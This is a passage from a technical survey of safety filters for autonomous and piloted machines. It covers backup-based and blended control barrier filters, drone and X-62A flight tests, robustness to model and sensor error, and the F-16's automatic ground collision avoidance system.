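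If α is suitable, the backup command satisfies all these conditions at every state in the implicit safe set. The backup controller uses only permitted inputs, so the quadratic program then always has a solution under the real input limits. For the car, full braking satisfies the conditions in every safe state only if α(h) is at least √(2h). With α(h) = 2h, a car 0.125 units from the wall at a speed of 0.5 can just stop, but the condition at τ = 0 requires a speed of at most 0.25, which no command can meet.

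The sensitivity matrix takes the most computation. A system with n state variables needs n equations for the path and n² more for the matrix, for a total of 72 in an aircraft model with eight variables and 182 in a drone model with 13. At every step, the filter must integrate these equations over the whole prediction, then solve a quadratic program with a constraint for each sampled point.

Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, reduce this cost and eliminate the quadratic program, which they say certification rules might not allow in flight. They consider only mixtures of the desired and backup commands,

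u_act = (1 − μ)u_des + μu_b

and look for the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the same conditions. At each sampled point i, the condition takes the form a_i + b_iμ ≥ 0. Here a_i is the amount by which the desired command satisfies the condition, negative if it fails, and b_i is the improvement from switching fully to the backup. The solution is

μ = max{0, the largest −a_i/b_i among points with b_i > 0}

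In the car example, the point τ = 1 has a = −1 and b = 2, so μ = 0.5. Equal parts of full acceleration and full braking again make the car coast.

This formula needs the sensitivity only in the two directions the machine would move under the desired command and under the backup command, so the number of equations falls from n + n² to 3n, which is 24 for the aircraft and 39 for the drone. A solution always exists for suitable α, because μ = 1 gives the backup command.

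The drawback is that every input gets the same weight. If the backup both rolls the aircraft and changes its load factor, the filter cannot apply the roll alone. Separate weights would allow this but would require an iterative solver again. Using a single weight does not restrict the filter when there is only one input and the backup is at the opposite extreme from the desired command, as with the car.

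Van Wijk and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The simulated aircraft flew at 200 metres per second towards a target behind a geofence. Its backup set consisted of level circles inside the fence, flown at a 45-degree bank with a radius of about 4 kilometres. Both the closed-form filter and the full quadratic program turned the aircraft and guided it smoothly along the fence.

### Optimising the escape plan

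A filter with a fixed backup controller can miss other escapes, so a *predictive safety filter* searches for one instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this problem at each step:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖ over u₀, …, u_{N−1}
subject to x₀ = the current state,
x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i), x_i in the constraint set and u_i in U for i = 0, …, N − 1,
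x_N in B

The filter sends u₀ and plans again at the next step. Only u₀ has to be close to the desired command, and the other commands can be anything that gets the machine safely to B. If the desired command leaves any escape within N steps, the filter passes it unchanged.

#### Why a solution persists

Suppose the filter has a plan that ends in B. If the model is exact, sending u₀ takes the machine to x₁ as planned, and the rest of the plan is still safe, as in Black-Box Simplex. If B is forward invariant under the backup controller, adding one backup command to the end gives a new plan of full length. The problem therefore has a solution at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

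Wabersich and Zeilinger assume less about B. Their controller must keep the machine within its constraints after it reaches B, but may let it leave B, so a full-length plan may not exist at the next step. If none exists, the filter looks for a plan with N − 1 steps, which is always available because the rest of the old plan is that long. It drops another step after each further failure. If N searches in a row fail, the machine has already reached B, and the controller for B takes over.

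The argument proves that a plan exists, but the solver may not find it in time. Hsu and colleagues note that a filter can fall back on the last plan it found, and that designers start the search from the old plan to speed it up. They also warn that the optimisation can require a lot of computation for systems with many state variables or complex constraints.

#### When the model is slightly wrong

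If the real machine does not arrive exactly at x₁, the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints along the plan. If a limit has the form "quantity ≤ 1", step i must satisfy the limit 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

The constant ε is the allowance for the first step. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation, and smaller values mean faster correction. The machine's guarantee holds with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough for these allowances.

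They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. A learning program had to swing it from hanging to upright with a weak motor, without passing upright by more than 5 degrees or swinging more than 60 degrees the other way. The program began with data only from near the hanging position. The backup set contained slow motion within 30 degrees of hanging, where the motor could be off. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, the program had swung the pendulum upright without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the program broke the limits.

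With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, each 20-step plan had to end in a set 38 percent narrower than the backup set. The researchers chose these values from random simulations, so the example demonstrates the method but does not prove a particular probability of safety.

In the later paper *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. Slack meant giving up the guarantee in the earlier car example, but here it lets the system recover after a disturbance has broken the assumptions.

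### Blending the commands

The cheapest use of h_I needs neither derivatives nor an optimiser. A *blended filter* sends

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I(x)})

where the designer chooses the positive constant β. With β = 2, the backup has a weight of 1 at the edge of the implicit safe set, 0.82 at h_I = 0.1, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1.

The filter keeps the state in the set because the state can leave only by crossing the edge, where h_I = 0 and λ = 1. There, the filter sends exactly the backup command, which keeps the state inside. The proof requires h_I and both controllers to be continuous. The filter also respects the input limits if every weighted average of two permitted inputs is also permitted.

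A blend of a left turn and a right turn around a tree may steer towards the tree at first. But h_I falls as the vehicle approaches, so the backup gets more weight until it takes over, while the vehicle can still avoid the tree.

Blending also places few requirements on h. The input does not have to appear in the derivative of h, and designers can combine constraints with a plain minimum instead of the smooth approximation that Molnar and colleagues used.

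The table compares the filters when the car is one unit from the wall, its speed is 1, and the driver asks for full acceleration. The values of α and β are the same as in the examples above, and the predictive filter plans in steps of 0.1.

| Filter | Acceleration sent to the car | Work per decision for an aircraft with eight state variables and two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 0 | 72 equations and a quadratic program |
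| Closed-form version | 0 | 24 equations |
| Predictive filter | 1 | Optimisation with 40 unknown inputs for a 20-step plan |
| Blended filter | 0.26 | 8 equations |

The predictive filter still allows full acceleration because the car could stop afterwards. Like the switching filter, it intervenes only at the last moment. Designers can make it intervene earlier by tightening its constraints.

#### Oscillation near the limit

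Blending can make the vehicle oscillate when the primary controller keeps pushing towards the limit. Suppose the car starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall and the driver holds full acceleration, as in the earlier comparison. With β = 2, the car reaches a speed of 1.04 and stops 0.015 units from the wall, after braking at up to 94 percent of full strength. It then rolls back until it is 0.77 units away, comes forward again to 0.12, and keeps oscillating about a point 0.35 units from the wall, where λ is one half and the two commands cancel. The oscillations shrink slowly because the filter pushes the car back towards this point but does little to damp its motion.

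Van Wijk and colleagues simulated the same system and found that the aircraft also rolled back and forth along the geofence under a blended filter, as λ switched between 0 and 1. They add that designers have to choose the blending function by hand.

An earlier comparison gave the opposite result. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) simulated an inverted pendulum and found that a backup barrier filter oscillated near the boundary when tuned to approach it quickly, while the blended filter did not. They attribute the oscillation to numerical instability in the optimisation. Blending may have done better here because the pendulum's backup controller damped its motion and brought it to rest, whereas the car's backup controller kept pushing it away from the wall.

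Blending can also restrict harmless commands. Near a fence, the filter weights the backup heavily on every input, so a pilot trying to fly quickly along it gets little control. A barrier filter uses the gradient to distinguish motion along the boundary from motion across it. Singletary and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for geofencing but important for avoiding other drones in a race. With several vehicles, blended filters can cause deadlock.

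### A racing drone at 104 kilometres an hour

The same racing drone paper reports outdoor flights with a 7-inch quadrotor. The filter's model had 13 state variables. The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller and took about 350 microseconds per decision, well within the 2.5 milliseconds between navigation updates. It changed the pilot's throttle and rotation-rate commands before the drone's existing flight controller carried them out.

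The backup controller brought the drone to a hover. Near a boundary, it also pushed the drone back inside, because a drone that stopped exactly at the edge would otherwise no longer respond to its pilot. The researchers divided h_I by the speed towards the barrier before computing the weight, so the filter could act early at high speed without making the drone sluggish when it flew slowly near a fence.

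In one test, the pilot flew at a virtual barrier at 104 kilometres an hour and kept trying to cross it. The drone began braking 15 metres away, tilted almost 90 degrees and stopped 1.7 metres short. Its average deceleration was about 3.2 g. In another test, the pilot sent no commands at an altitude of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres an hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. The barrier was set at half a metre.

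The researchers plotted four more flights, and in each one the pilot reached a barrier two to four times. The drone never left the permitted volume, and the pilot always kept some control. The simulations had predicted the two main tests well, although the simulated drone stopped only 0.12 metres from the horizontal barrier. These are good results for a small computer and a fast drone, but the tests involved flat boundaries at known positions and no other aircraft.

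### The VISTA flight tests

A jet is harder to protect because it cannot stop and hover. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe flights of Guardrails, a blended filter, on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that Molnar and colleagues had simulated. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The tests, conducted with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024, covered 14 test points over five flights.

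#### The model and the escape manoeuvre

Guardrails predicts the aircraft's motion with eight state variables: roll, pitch and yaw angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. Its two inputs are the commanded roll rate and the commanded load factor. The model treats the aircraft as a point, sets its angle of attack and sideslip to zero, ignores wind, and has no equation for changes in airspeed. It assumes that roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. For the load factor N, this means

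Ṅ = (u_N − N)/τ_N

where u_N is the command and τ_N is the time constant of the response.

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a fence without changing altitude, so it serves both the geofence and the altitude limits. A steady level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, and its radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed. A 60-degree bank therefore needs 2 g and a 75-degree bank needs about 3.9 g. The backup set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed the turn.

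Guardrails enforced the load factor limits by clamping the command between 0.2 and 4 g, without using the escape manoeuvre. In the model, the load factor N approaches its command without overshooting, so limiting the command is enough to limit N.

#### What the pilot tried

A human pilot flew every test and deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limits | Pilot's attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
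| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Command stayed within the limits, measured value overshot by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | No violation, but mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then commanded rolls towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
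| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both together, nose about 5 degrees down | Aircraft banked about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | No fence or floor violation, slight load factor overshoots |

In one combined test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees and held it parallel to the fence while the pilot tried to roll towards it. When the pilot turned away, Guardrails returned control. The pilot then turned hard towards the fence from the other side while descending, reached the altitude floor at the same time, and pulled back on the stick. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited the command to 4 g.

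In the altitude test, the filter also had to leave the pilot partly in control, which it did, as λ stayed below 1 throughout. When the pilot moved away from a limit, λ fell quickly, so the filter restricted motion towards the limit much more than motion away from it.

#### Flaws and limits of the evidence

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, which is encouraging given how hard the pilot tried to cause a violation. But 14 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the tests were independent and equally likely to fail, a true failure rate of up to about 19 percent would still be consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. The 14 successes also include tests in which the measured load factor briefly exceeded its limit.

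These overshoots occurred because the real actuators are more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The researchers say that adding a margin to the commanded limit would eliminate the overshoots, and so would treating load factor as a state to protect and modelling the actuators better.

Blending caused the bouncing near the altitude limits. While the pilot pushed towards a limit, λ fluctuated and control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup. A blending function that gave the backup more weight would reduce the bouncing, but also the pilot's authority, which the researchers chose to preserve. Guardrails also activated relatively far from the altitude floor, which counts as a nuisance activation if the pilot could still have continued safely.

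The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified model, not to the aircraft. The researchers cite theory and robot experiments in which filters based on simple models also protected more complicated machines. That work supports their approach but does not verify this model's error bounds for an F-16. In some tests, for example, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the model cannot predict. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack to prevent such losses.

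The choice of turn direction can also violate the theorem's requirement that the backup command vary continuously. When the left and right turns are equally long, a tiny change in heading can reverse the command. The paper gives a controller that could produce a similar turn but omits the details of the one used in flight, so readers cannot check how the flight controller handled this case.

No AI pilot flew in these tests, although the X-62A can carry one and the paper presents Guardrails as a filter for both human and AI pilots. The blending law treats commands from any source the same way, so a human trying to exceed the limits is a relevant test. But an AI pilot could command the aircraft differently, including with rapid changes that might excite the oscillations. The paper's first author, Andrew Singletary, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops commercial safety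 technology from this research, so an independent repetition would strengthen the evidence.

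## Keeping the guarantee when the model or the sensors are wrong

The safety proofs so far rest on five assumptions: the filter's dynamics match the real machine, disturbances stay within a known bound, the filter knows the exact state, commands take effect at once, and the filter checks continuously. No real machine meets all five. Engineers can allow for an error of limited size in each and prove safety for every error within the limit. The proof no longer applies if a real error exceeds its limit, and allowing for these errors means the filter has to keep the machine further from danger.

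### Disturbances

To allow for disturbances such as wind or an error in the model, Hobbs and colleagues add a separate term w to the dynamics:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w, with w in a set W

A function h is a *robust control barrier function* if, at every state in the safe set, some permitted input satisfies

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g₁(x)u + ∇h·g₂(x)w ≥ −α(h(x)) for every w in W

W usually contains infinitely many disturbances, which would give the quadratic program infinitely many constraints. If W is a polytope, checking its corners is enough. Every point in W is a weighted average of the corners, and the left-hand side is linear in w, so its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. If the constraint holds at every corner, it therefore holds throughout W. Since w does not multiply u, the corner constraints differ only by a constant, so the filter needs only the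 strictest one.

For the slope or tailwind in the earlier wall example, the corners of W are −0.2 and 0.2, and the forward push of 0.2 gives the stricter condition. It reduces the usable braking to 0.8, which lengthens the stopping distance by 25 percent, from x₂²/2 to x₂²/1.6. The old function −2x₁ − x₂² no longer works because the robust condition on its edge requires u ≤ −1.2, and full braking is only u = −1. It can be replaced with −1.6x₁ − x₂². One unit from the wall at a speed of 1, with α(h) = h, the filter now brakes at 70 percent of full strength instead of 50 percent.

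### Reachable tubes

A filter that simulates a recovery has to allow for every path the disturbance could produce. At each moment the possible states form a reachable set, and over the whole recovery these sets form a *reachable tube*. The recovery is safe if the tube never touches the unsafe set and ends entirely inside a backup set that the disturbance cannot push the machine out of.

Exact tubes usually take too long to compute. *Mixed monotonicity* encloses them in boxes by tracking a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. The lower bound changes at the lowest rate that the other bounds and the disturbance allow, and the upper bound at the highest. For instance, if increasing one variable lowers the rate of change of another, the lower bound on the second uses the upper bound on the first. This turns a system with n variables and a disturbance into one with 2n variables and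 no disturbance, and a single simulation of it gives a box for every moment.

Suppose the car is one unit from the wall, moving toward it at a speed of 1, and brakes fully. The lower bounds assume braking of 1.2 and the upper bounds assume 0.8. After one time unit, the car is between 0.4 and 0.6 units from the wall, with a speed between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper bound on its position never comes closer to the wall than 0.375 units, so the recovery is safe.

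The boxes are sometimes looser than this. For a weight on a frictionless spring, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, a square of possible states rotates without changing size, but the computed box grows by a factor of e every time unit. After three time units it is about 20 times as wide as at the start.

#### Two drones in flight

*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) describes flights of two 700-gram quadrotors that used these boxes. Both drones stayed in one vertical plane, which left eight state variables: four velocities, two roll angles and two relative distances. The backup controller imitated springs and dampers that settle the drones one metre apart both horizontally and vertically.

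At each step, the onboard computer predicted up to one second ahead and searched for the moment when the box lay deepest inside the backup set. To save time, it checked only nine moments, clustered around the best one from the previous step. The function h is concave, so its lowest value over a box is at one of the 256 corners. A full decision typically took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter ran 100 times a second. When the primary controller sent both drones to the same point, the filter kept them apart.

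The flights are good evidence that the method is fast enough, but weak evidence that it withstands disturbances. The filter allowed for unmodelled accelerations of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared vertically and a two-hundredth of that horizontally. At the vertical limit, a drone would be pushed only a twentieth of a millimetre off course in one second, so any real gust would exceed that limit. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and the model treated thrust and roll rate as instantly controllable. The number of corners also doubles with each added variable, reaching 65,536 for 16 variables.

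The published algorithm also checks only that some box lies inside the backup set. It does not test the earlier boxes for a collision, so a car that drove through the wall and reversed back out would pass the check.

### Errors in the estimated state

Sensors give the filter an estimate x̂, and a command that is safe at x̂ may be unsafe at the true state. The direct remedy is to require the barrier condition at every state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the sensors show the car one unit from the wall at a speed of 1, and each figure may be off by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the car is 0.9 units away at a speed of 1.1 and, with no disturbance, needs 73 percent braking instead of 50 percent.

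For complicated systems, finding the worst state at every step is hard. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the search with a margin:

∇h·f(x̂) + ∇h·g(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here ε is the largest possible error in the state estimate. L₁ limits how fast ∇h·f and α(h) can change with the state, and L₂ does the same for ∇h·g. The margin depends on the size of the command because an error in the state estimate also causes an error in the command's predicted effect, and a larger command makes that error larger.

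The simplification can make the condition much stricter than necessary. If the constants must hold for speeds up to 2, the condition requires 112 percent braking in the example, so no permitted command satisfies it, although 73 percent is enough. The 2020 definition sets no limits on the input. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined the idea with backup sets and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a different inequality with stronger guarantees for the same kind of error.

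Sensor error also makes a filter that simulates its recovery start the simulation from the wrong state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one, and requires the whole tube to be safe and to end in the backup set. The paper proves that there is then always a permitted command that keeps the true state safe. The proof requires the estimation error to be bounded inside the backup set, so a drone that navigates by camera might use a backup set where the camera has plenty of visual features to track.

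The tube width given by their general formula grows exponentially with time, and they acknowledge that the formula may be impractical for some systems. In the wall example with errors of 0.1, the formula allows for an error of 2.8 after three time units. But if the simulated car and the real one carry out the same commands, their positions can differ by at most 0.4. Designers who know the structure of their system can often calculate a much narrower tube.

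Sensors may be unable to observe part of the state. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for a robot in an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The filter passes a command only if the robot could still stop within space it has already observed to be free. New observations can only add to this space, so the guarantee continues to hold. This reasoning fails when people are walking around, because they can enter space that was free when the robot observed it. A limit on ordinary error also does not cover a broken sensor that reports false data. Such failures have led to airliner accidents and are why the F-16's ground collision system checks the integrity of its inputs.

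### Delay and the time between checks

Suppose a command takes 0.2 time units to reach the brakes. The filter can't cancel the commands it has already sent, but it can use them to simulate the car 0.2 time units ahead and apply its test to the predicted state. If the car is one unit from the wall at a speed of 1 and the commands already sent are for full acceleration, the next command will take effect 0.78 units from the wall at a speed of 1.2. The car then needs 0.72 units to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.06. A filter that ignored the delay would calculate a margin of 0.5.

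If the delay varies, the filter has to allow for the whole range. In this case, a disturbance of 0.2 also adds an error of up to 0.04 to the predicted speed and up to 0.004 to the predicted position, and the filter can treat these as errors in the state. If the actuators respond gradually, the model needs extra state variables.

The barrier condition also assumes that the filter acts continuously. For a filter that acts every Δt, Hsu and colleagues require α(h) to be less than h/Δt, so that h cannot reach zero within one step at its present rate. They neglect changes in that rate during the step, so the rule can fail. For example, if the filter acts every 0.1 time units with α(h) = 9h, which satisfies the rule, it lets a car 0.0644 units from the wall at a speed of 0.2 accelerate fully for one step. The car is then 0.0394 units away at a speed of 0.3 and needs 0.045 units to stop, so it hits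 the wall.

Practical filters therefore add a margin. For this car, requiring ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0.2 instead of ≥ 0 covers the most the rate can change during a step. If no permitted command meets the stricter condition, the filter brakes fully, which stops h from falling.

### What a stated probability covers

Every margin described so far requires a known limit on the error, which is often unavailable. Engineers can instead estimate a limit from data and accept a small risk that it is wrong. The strength of the resulting guarantee depends on what that risk covers. For example, if each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a violation, a system running at ten steps a second has a 3.5 percent chance of at least one violation in an hour.

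*Conformal prediction* gives such limits without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of errors. Suppose engineers make 99 calibration runs, record the largest model error in each, and take the 90th smallest as their limit r. A hundredth run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred, so its largest error stays within r with a probability of at least 90 percent. For n runs and an accepted risk δ, the rank to use is (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. The filter then enforces

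∇h·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h‖r

where f̂ is the model and the right-hand side allows for an error pointing in the worst direction.

The 90 percent guarantee applies to a whole run of the same length as the calibration runs, under the same controller and from a starting state drawn from the same distribution. It is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and over starting states, so the machine could still fail every time from a rare starting state.

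#### The filter changes its own data

Installing the filter changes the controller, which violates the requirement that the controller stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this change invalidates the guarantee. A system must keep x ≥ 0. Its model is ẋ = u, but in reality ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so commands move the system in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. The calibration controller always sends a small negative command, which moves the real system away from the limit, so every calibration run is safe. In the model, that command moves the system towards the limit, so the filter replaces it with a positive one, and the measured margin makes that command larger. With the paper's settings, the real system then violates the limit with probability 1.

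The model in this example is very wrong, but the paper also simulates a less extreme case, a robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles. The error was supposed to stay within its limit in 90 percent of runs. It did so in 66.8 percent of runs when the limit was calibrated once, 87.2 percent when it was recalibrated after every batch of runs, and 99.8 percent with the paper's method. The robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods, so the simulation is evidence that a stated probability can be false, but not that the new method prevents collisions.

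Their method adds an allowance for the change of controller. If r is the current margin and q is the limit measured with it, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where κ describes how strongly a change in the margin can affect the model error. With r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is 1.62. The guarantee holds for each new batch of runs, but not for the first, whose margin the designers have to choose some other way. Calculating κ also requires limits on how fast the real dynamics can vary, and the general formula for it grows exponentially with the length of a run.

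#### Testing the finished filter

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) avoids the circularity by fixing the whole switching filter before testing it on starting states drawn independently from the conditions of use. If k of N trials fail, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With no failures in 1,000 trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 99.7 percent of runs are safe. Showing with the same confidence that no more than one run in a billion fails would take about three billion flawless trials, and the results would no longer apply if the weather, the traffic or the machine changed.

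### How much error to assume

Margins add up quickly. Suppose the driver is accelerating fully and the car's measured speed is 1. The table gives the measured distance from the wall at which the filter has to stop passing the driver's command.

| Error allowed for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Disturbance of up to 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Position and speed each wrong by up to 0.1 | 0.71 |
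| Delay of 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 between checks | 0.71 |
| All four | 1.82 |

Together the four errors more than triple the distance. They add 1.32 units, more than the 0.98 total of their separate effects, because a car that gains speed during the delay then has to stop with weaker brakes.

A filter can become useless in this way, as the one on the racing cars did when it took over almost all the driving from the neural network. Robots that assume the worst of everyone around them suffer from the *freezing robot problem*, in which no movement seems safe. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Assuming a milder worst case doesn't solve the problem if the assumption is false, because the proof then doesn't apply to the real machine.

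The usual response is to estimate the error during operation, so that the filter allows only for the disturbance actually present. If the car measures that the slope currently reduces its braking by 0.1, it can stop from a speed of 1 in 0.56 units instead of the 0.63 that the fixed limit requires. But if the slope steepens just as the car starts to brake, and the reduction grows to 0.2, the car hits the wall at a speed of 0.33.

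Filters that adapt to other people's behaviour run the same risk. They narrow the range of actions they expect from a driver or pedestrian as they observe that person. Hsu and colleagues note that these filters usually can no longer guarantee safety for all time unless designers add assumptions about human behaviour. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses recent prediction errors to decide when a learned filter should switch to its backup. Adaptive conformal inference controls the share of wrong predictions over a long period, but a single wrong prediction could still cause a crash. The paper also does not assume that the backup is perfectly safe.

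Online estimation can keep a strict guarantee if designers know how fast the disturbance can change. If the slope's effect grows by at most 0.05 per time unit, the car needs 0.57 units to stop, which still saves most of the difference. Designers no longer have to assume the worst slope anywhere on the road, but they must be able to rule out sudden changes, such as a patch of ice.

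## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9 g. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student usually noticed tunnel vision at high g but had no such warning that day. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "pull up", and the instructor, flying another F-16, shouted over the radio for the student to recover.

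Neither could help an unconscious pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) says such a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and that the pilot then needs another 15 to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the F-16 upright and pulled up. The student woke during the maneuver and began pulling up too, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

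Auto GCAS is a safety filter whose primary controller is the pilot. It guards against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents.

Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. Warnings have to come earlier than an automatic recovery, to give the pilot time to react, so pilots often found them annoying and ignored them or switched them off.

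### One cycle of the system

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, Auto GCAS repeats the following steps:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from GPS and inertial navigation.
2. It scans the map around the projected path and reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points.
3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery.
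4. It compares that path with the terrain profile plus a buffer.
5. If the two touch, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. It returns control once the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain.

If z(τ) is the predicted height after τ seconds, p(τ) the terrain profile at that point and b the buffer, the recovery starts when

min over τ of [z(τ) − p(τ) − b] ≤ 0

Automatic ground collision avoidance is a latched switching filter that simulates its backup controller, as described earlier. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the system gets closer to triggering, so the pilot can see a recovery coming.

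A conscious pilot can pull harder than the system does. The first pilot saved by Auto GCAS pulled 7 g and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery alone would have.

The F-16 uses the same roll and pull every time, so engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance and the computer has little to calculate. But the system can't turn away from a mountain, even where a turn would work and a climb would not. Burns said that a heavily loaded transport aircraft might need to escape sideways.

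### When a recovery comes too early

The timing is based on a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues. Pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The anxiety ratings helped to identify runs in which a pilot accidentally started the recovery sooner or later than intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

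The researchers measured timing by the *time available*, the time left until the last moment a recovery would still work. A recovery that starts with zero time available just scrapes the ground. From the results, they set the nuisance limit at 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Burns said the designers aimed to start the recovery with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available.

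Earlier systems had used height above the ground instead of time. A simple calculation shows the difficulty with that. Suppose an aircraft dives with its wings level at an angle θ below the horizon and a constant speed V, then pulls up at a load factor n. The dive angle shrinks at the rate g(n − cos θ)/V while the aircraft loses height at the rate V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating over the dive angle gives the height lost in the pull-up:

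Δz = (V²/g) ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

The table applies this to a 5 g pull-up at 400 knots over flat ground. It leaves out the time needed to roll the aircraft and build up the load factor, so real recoveries need more height.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height with 1.5 s available | Height with 0.25 to 0.8 s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 ft | 230 ft | 80 to 150 ft |
| 30° | 470 ft | 970 ft | 550 to 740 ft |
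| 45° | 1,000 ft | 1,720 ft | 1,120 to 1,380 ft |
| 60° | 1,670 ft | 2,550 ft | 1,810 to 2,140 ft |

Under the 1.5-second rule, a fixed limit of 1,720 feet would be exactly right for a 45-degree dive. It would start the recovery with about 14 seconds available in a 10-degree dive and leave almost no margin in a 60-degree dive.

The F-22 uses a preset altitude, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a "line in the sky". Its designers kept AFRL's recovery manoeuvre but left out the terrain scanning. The system is simpler as a result, but it cannot protect the aircraft from ground that rises above the line.

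Lyons and colleagues report that the same time limit suits all aircraft, provided the recovery uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability. That condition is a problem for light aircraft, because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, describe 53 flights of an experimental version for light aircraft that could select from several escape paths. They found few nuisance activations and concluded that gentle recoveries might be enough when several paths are available, although the tests also uncovered critical software deficiencies.

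### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
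3. *Prevent collisions.*

This ranking reverses the usual definition of a safety filter, which puts safety first and closeness to the desired command second. In practice, the designers treat the first two requirements as constraints and prevent as many collisions as they can within them. Applied literally, the ranking would favour a system that never intervened.

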